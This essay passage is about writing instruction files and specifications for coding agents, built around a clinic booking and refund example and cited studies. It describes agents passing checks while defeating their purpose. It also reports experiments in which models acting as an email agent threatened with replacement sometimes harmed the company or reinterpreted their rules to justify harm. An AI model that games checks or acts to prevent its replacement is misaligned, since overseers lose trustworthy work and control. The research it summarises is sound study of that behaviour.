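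When the researchers removed all comparable code, every model preferred the same implementation in each pair. When the existing code consistently used the other implementation, and the task told agents to follow existing conventions, they copied it in 359 of 360 trials. Nearby code influenced them most. Agents adopted an implementation in 96% of trials when three files for the same kind of data used it, but in only 4% when the three files handled another kind of data.

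The researchers then asked two of the agents for versions that no existing file used. A rule that named the desired version and gave it priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, and a code snippet showing the desired version succeeded in 38. Without either, the agents never produced the desired version. The snippet may have done worse because it came without a statement of priority. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

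So repeating what the neighbouring code already does adds little. An instruction is worth writing when it tells the agent to depart from that code, and it should make clear that it takes priority over the existing pattern.

Named actions fail when the author didn't foresee the occasion, or when the action no longer serves its purpose. They can also fail because the work is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. One prompt gave an exact procedure: assume they are, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a coding agent could write a short program to check the list. Still, if a program can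 carry out a procedure, the instruction file should name the program instead of describing the steps.

### Results a machine can check

Suppose the clinics want a search for free time to take at most 200 milliseconds, and don't want `holds.py` to import anything from `billing.py`. An agent can keep trying until a check for each requirement passes, though neither requirement tells it how to write the code. The checks work even if the agent has ignored the instruction file. Breunig (2026) argues in *Learnings from a No-Code Library* that a tool meant to control an agent's work should be able to block a change, because agents can ignore written advice.

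An agent can pass a check and still defeat the check's purpose. It could meet the time limit by reusing the results of an earlier search, but then it might offer patients appointments that somebody has just taken. It could avoid the forbidden import by copying the billing code into `holds.py`, which leaves the team with two versions to maintain. The team can add checks against both tricks, but only after somebody has thought of them.

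In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Chen and Cheng (2026) had a language model build a system for Scrum, a method of organising software teams. They used about 1,300 generated tests and 28 checks that block unsuitable code. One of those checks applies 188 rules. Their approach follows the architect Christopher Alexander, who held that designers can't directly perceive that a design fits its surroundings and can only notice particular misfits. Passing every check therefore shows only that a program has none of the misfits on the list, and Chen and Cheng say the list is never complete. They leave it to people to judge whether the specification fits the world.

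The checks themselves may be wrong. Breunig published the library whenwords as a specification with about 750 tests and no code. The library turns timestamps into phrases such as "five hours ago". Users pointed out that some tests contradicted the specification's rounding rule.

### Reasons and priorities

A reason can help in situations its author never considered. Suppose somebody asks an agent to merge duplicate patient records. The rule against deleting appointments doesn't cover this, but an agent that knows about the disputed charges can work out that the merged record must keep its links to cancelled appointments so that staff can answer complaints.

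A priority does the same for conflicts between goals. If the file puts a complete record ahead of speed, an agent trying to speed up searches can rule out discarding old appointments. Reasons and priorities fail when a reader can't tell how broadly they apply. The disputes are a reason to keep cancelled appointments, but not necessarily for ten years, and patients' privacy is a reason to delete them sooner. Unless the team ranks the two, an agent has to guess how to balance them. It might also apply the first reason too broadly and keep every expired hold in case somebody disputes one.

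An author can test whether the reason for a rule is useful by giving one reader the rule alone and another the rule with its reason, then asking both to decide a new case. If their answers match, the reason added nothing for that case. If their answers differ, the author can say which is right.

### Judgements of likeness and good design

An agent could defend either version of the vaccination mornings as simple. The special marker leaves the existing code for holds untouched, while the long hold avoids a second way of reserving time. As Naur pointed out, simplicity is a comparison with alternatives, so to judge it the reader needs to know the alternatives and what the program may have to do next. Two competent strangers could agree with "keep it simple" and build different versions, and only somebody with the theory could tell them which one the team meant. "Treat similar cases alike" and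 "store only relevant information" have the same weakness.

A team can convert part of a judgement into something easier to follow. A limit on the complexity of each function is checkable, for instance, although it catches only one sort of needless complication. For the rest, the team can correct drafts, as group A did with group B's. *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming* describes a developer working with an agent on Brighter, an established messaging framework. The developer wanted a tool that checks users' configuration:

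- The agent's first design overlooked the different levels at which configuration happens, so the developer explained them.
- The second design recognised that the tool needed a model of Brighter's message pipelines, but made no use of the existing code that builds them. The developer explained how to use it.
- The third design did use that code. The developer then noticed that another part of the repository already had a way of expressing the rules the tool needed.

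Each correction would have fit in an instruction file, but Brighter is too large for anyone to list every part that might matter to a future tool.

### A refund that is one cent out

Suppose the clinics' program also sends invoices, and the instruction file contains this rule: "Round the total of each document, not its lines." A patient books two travel vaccinations, each costing 9.00 euros plus 12.5% tax, or 10.125 euros in all. The invoice comes to 20.25 euros. Without the rule, the agent might have written code that rounds each line to 10.13 and charges 20.26.

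The patient then cancels one vaccination, and a week later the other. Each refund is a separate document with a total of 10.125, which the program rounds up to 10.13. Every document follows the rule, but the clinics charged 20.25 and refunded 20.26.

If the team adds the reason, "Refunds must cancel the charge", an agent can work out that the second refund has to be 20.25 − 10.13 = 10.12. But 10.12 isn't the correctly rounded total of that document, so the agent must also conclude that the reason takes priority over the rounding rule. The team would do well to write that down too. It can also turn the reason into a test:

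```python
def test_refunds_cancel_charge():
    invoice = charge(["10.125", "10.125"])
    first = refund(invoice, item=0)
    second = refund(invoice, item=1)
    assert first + second == invoice.total
```

Another patient pays 110 dollars for a charge of 100 euros, at a time when a euro costs 1.10 dollars. By the time of the refund, a euro costs 1.20 dollars. Returning 110 dollars costs the clinics only 91.67 euros, which leaves 8.33 euros of the charge in the books. Returning the value of 100 euros gives the patient 120 dollars, ten more than they paid. Either refund cancels the charge in some sense, and neither the reason nor the test settles which one the team wants. More sentences can:

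| Sentence in the file | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Round the total of each document, not its lines. | The invoice comes to 20.25 | Two refunds return 20.26 |
| Refunds must cancel the charge, even against the rounding rule. | The second refund is 10.12 | A refund in dollars after the rate has moved |
| Return the amount the patient paid, in the currency they used. | The patient gets 110 dollars | Where the remaining 8.33 euros go in the books |
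| Record exchange differences as a gain or loss. | The 8.33 euros count as a gain | A late cancellation, for which the clinics keep part of the charge |

Late cancellation is the most awkward of these cases because the earlier reason now leads to the wrong result. Refunding the whole charge would return money that the clinics meant to keep, so the team has to revise an old sentence as well as add a new one.

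The list has no end, because the clinics may always accept a new kind of payment or face a new tax. Ryle's regress applies too, since somebody still has to decide what counts as "cancel" or "paid". Rules can also conflict with each other, and a file with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten rules and 19,900 for two hundred. Few of these pairs will matter, but the author can't check them all.

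Long lists of rules are also hard for models to use. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models on scenarios with as many as 200 rules. Some models missed rules or applied exceptions whose conditions weren't met. One model applied an exception because of an email that only promised a draft. Other answers applied individual rules plausibly but didn't get from the intermediate results to the right conclusion.

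An author can still stop adding cases at a sensible point. Refunding an invoice in parts is common, so the sentence about it is worth including. For a refund in a foreign currency to a patient who paid partly with a voucher, telling the agent to ask is probably less work than writing a rule.

### The specification is the program

Naur's worry about patches assumes that a program's code lasts and that people keep changing it. If an agent can write the whole program again from its specification, there is no old design for a patch to spoil. A team that wants a change edits the specification and generates new code. Naur similarly advised rewriting dead programs from scratch instead of trying to revive them.

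Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, supports this view with an experiment. (In *Knowledge as Code*, he gives the central role to the code.) The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent. It covers the command-line options, the handling of conversations, tools and errors, and the loop in which the agent receives a task, calls tools and observes the results.
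2. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, received the specification and a one-line instruction to implement it in a single Python file. The resulting agent worked without manual edits.
3. The new agent received the same specification and the same instruction, and wrote another agent.

Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand. He writes the sequence like this, where s is the specification and F turns a specification and a coding agent into an implementation:

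agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

He compares this to a compiler that can compile its own source code. He argues that the specification is the lasting artifact and the code is disposable, because two different builders produced a correct program from the same text. In his view, teams should therefore review the specification instead of the code, and improve the program by improving the specification.

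Monperrus also cites larger projects. The company StrongDM publishes only the specification of its program Attractor, which runs to about 34,900 words. At OpenAI, a team of three to seven engineers used Codex to build a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The team treats its documentation folder as the reference. Monperrus calls that code regenerable, but he doesn't report that anyone has discarded it and generated it again.

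### What the model already knew

The agents had information beyond the 926-word specification. Coding agents have public documentation and many open-source examples, and recent models have probably seen a good deal of both in training. Monperrus reports that earlier or smaller models given a specification like this produce code that doesn't run or doesn't behave correctly. The model therefore supplies something the text lacks, although this could be programming skill as much as knowledge of coding agents.

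The specification also covers only the software around the language model. The generated program sends its requests to that model, which does the programming, and no 926-word text could specify the model. So when the agent "implements itself", it reproduces a fairly short loop that calls the model.

Researchers could separate knowledge from skill by changing the specification. They could specify a coding agent that differs from ordinary ones in a dozen arbitrary ways, then count how many of those differences remain in each generation. They could also try a specification of the same length for a program whose purpose is specific to one organisation.

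In Zhu and colleagues' trials without any comparable code, the models relied on prior knowledge to fill in what they weren't told. All four returned identifiers as numbers when given no indication of which type to use. An author who wants numbers can therefore leave the type unstated, but one who wants text must specify it, and nothing in the document shows when that instruction is missing.

Monperrus suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two models and comparing the results, since differences reveal ambiguity. This misses the gaps that the models all fill in the same way. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the models had the same preference in all six pairs. If the team wanted identifiers as text, two models would probably have made the same wrong choice.

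Chen and Cheng describe the model as a builder trained on many codebases but native to none, whose work drifts towards mainstream conventions. That helps when a team wants something conventional. Their own Scrum system combines several architectural styles in a particular way, and they wrote 64 specifications for its four main clusters of data. The system does a different job from Monperrus's agent, so comparing the lengths of their specifications proves little, but we would expect this difference if local conventions take more words to describe.

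### Twenty open choices

*The Spec-Code Gap* quotes the programmer Hillel Wayne, who describes a specification as an abstraction of code. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, and a more precise specification allows fewer. If a specification leaves 20 independent yes-or-no choices open, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) programs satisfy it. Each sentence that settles one choice halves the number. Settling them all takes 20 answers, whether the author writes them in English or in Python.

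These choices can be large. On a Thoughtworks podcast, one speaker describes leaving a specification so loose that the AI could decide whether to add a database.

How many of the 20 answers an author must write down depends on how well the model guesses. If it makes each choice as the team would with probability p, independently of the others, all 20 come out right with probability p²⁰:

| Chance of guessing each choice correctly | Chance of guessing all 20 correctly |
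|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A short specification can work for a familiar kind of software, because the usual answer to most questions it leaves open is also the one the author wants. When the software serves a local purpose, the usual answer may be wrong more often than not. For example, a clinic that wants to withhold part of the refund when a patient cancels late, unless the patient was in hospital, has to state both the rule and the exception.

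Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, argues that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI for managing coding agents, which OpenAI published with a specification so that others could generate their own version. The specification includes lists of database fields, a start-up procedure in pseudocode, and formulas. One of them sets the wait before a failed task runs again:

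delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

The result is in milliseconds, so the program waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a default maximum of five minutes. An ordinary sentence could express this, but it would have to be just as exact.

Even so, the specification wasn't enough for Claude Code to produce a working program. Gonzalez asked it to build Symphony in Haskell, and the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty repository. She adds that most implementations of the data format YAML don't fully conform to its specification, even though that specification is very detailed and comes with tests.

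She made only one attempt, in a less common language and with a model that newer ones have since surpassed, so it is weak evidence of how often this would fail today. The specification is also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Her argument is right about a specification that fixes every choice, but most authors don't care about every choice. Monperrus tells them to leave out data structures and libraries for that reason. He also advises treating any behaviour that the specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined.

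That works until users start to rely on behavior the specification doesn't define. Suppose the clinics' program happens to list free appointments from earliest to latest, and receptionists get used to offering the first one. If the team regenerates the program and the order changes, the receptionists will see a fault even though the program still meets the specification.

The larger projects that Breunig surveyed also relied on more than prose. People who used agents to rebuild the Bash command shell, the Python language and a C compiler used existing test collections, which contain decisions that earlier developers made over many years. There were still long discussions about how to implement particular features. According to Breunig, Anthropic's agents got the C compiler's test failure rate down to 1%, but fixing one fault kept breaking something else. He concludes that writing the code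 leads to new decisions, which the team then has to add to the specification.

Regenerating the code also leaves Naur's problem in the specification. When the clinics ask for vaccination mornings, someone has to decide whether to describe them as long holds or as a separate idea with its own rules. Either description may produce a program that passes its tests today, but after ten years of adding separate ideas, the specification could be as hard to extend as the compiler in Naur's first case. An author can append each request without a theory of the program, but the next author will find it harder to tell how the requests fit together.

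### Rules with and without reasons

If reasons help a reader with unforeseen cases, agents given reasons should handle those cases better than agents given only rules. The most direct test would be to give coding agents the same instruction file with and without its reasons, then set them tasks the file's author hadn't considered. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet, but there is related evidence from training.

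In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of a document about how a model should behave, all with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. They trained Qwen models on texts discussing one of the versions, then on examples of good behaviour. They then had the models act as a company's email agent that finds out it may be replaced and has an opportunity to do harm to prevent this, a situation quite unlike the ordinary conversations in the examples.

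Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference between them was in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action:

| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Because the two longer documents were the same length, the advantage of reasons over subrules doesn't come from the amount of text.

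In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same statements about cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One model had first learned that these preferences came from valuing affordability, and the other that they came from favouring American things. Each model then generalised from the examples according to the reason it had learned, so the first favoured affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

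Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar effect with Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI did the right thing reduced its rate of misconduct in test scenarios from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. The test scenarios resembled the training ones, so this is weaker evidence about unforeseen cases.

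Models can also stick to a rule when its purpose plainly calls for an exception. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked people and models whether they would buy a friend flour for a birthday cake if the friend had set a limit of $10 and the flour cost $10.01. Most people (92.3%) would buy it, while the models almost always refused. Asking models to reason within an ethical framework didn't help, because they justified keeping to the limit on ethical grounds. Training OpenAI models on 50 people's explanations of their decisions made the models' choices more like people's, even in unrelated scenarios. Training only on the decisions worked less well. All these models now have successors, which may be less rigid.

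A team may want an agent to follow some rules strictly. If the agent wrongly makes an exception to the rule against deleting appointments, the data may be lost. It would help to mark such rules as allowing exceptions only with a person's approval, which is itself a kind of priority.

All three studies changed the models' weights, whereas an instruction file only adds text to the input. Two other sources come closer to that situation. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a prompt that makes a model identify the user's goal, classify the rule and weigh the outcomes before deciding on an exception. A blog post, *anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (2026), describes an informal test of an instruction to turn off coloured output when running commands. Models followed it more often when it included the reason, that colour codes waste tokens. But the test measured whether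 models follow a rule in the situation it was written for, and reasons matter most in situations the rule didn't anticipate.

The evidence therefore makes it plausible that reasons in an instruction file help, but it doesn't show how much. Li and colleagues' three documents would be a good model for the missing experiment. Some agents could get a file with only the rounding rules, others a file that also gives the reasons, and others a file as long as the second but with more rules in place of the reasons. All of them would have to handle the dollar refund, and the clinics' accountant could judge the results.

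### What to write first

An author can start by giving an agent a few typical tasks without an instruction file and noting where the results differ from what the team wanted. It's worth first writing the instructions that would have prevented those mistakes, because the model's defaults and the neighbouring code supply most of the rest. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly advise developers to include only necessary instructions that aren't already in the README.

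The reasons and priorities behind those lines should come next, because an agent usually can't infer them from the code and a later maintainer needs them to tell which rules are obsolete.

Teams will make many of these decisions while the agent is working. Each time a developer commits code, Breunig's tool Plumb searches the code changes and the agent's conversations for such decisions. The developer approves or rejects each one, and Plumb adds the approved ones to the specification. Breunig has found the record useful for asking why a piece of code exists, but he has used Plumb mainly on its own code and calls it untested on large projects.

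Checkable results belong in tests or blocking checks, with one line in the instruction file naming the command that runs them. The file's author can leave out general appeals to simplicity or good design. Describing a change the team rejected, and why, gives an agent more guidance than such appeals do. The author should also list the situations in which the agent must stop and ask.

Corneli, Danoff and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns for a New Generation*, offer a template with room for most of this. It describes a situation, a tension within it, an action and the reason for the action. With a line added for questions that need a person, the rule about refunds could look like this:

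```
Context:  A patient cancels part of an invoice.
If:       We round the total of every document.
However:  Two rounded refunds can exceed the charge.
Then:     Make the last refund whatever is left.
Because:  Refunds must cancel the charge.
Ask:      Foreign currencies, late cancellations.
```

Corneli and colleagues show that agents can write and use patterns in this form, but not that agents do better work with them.
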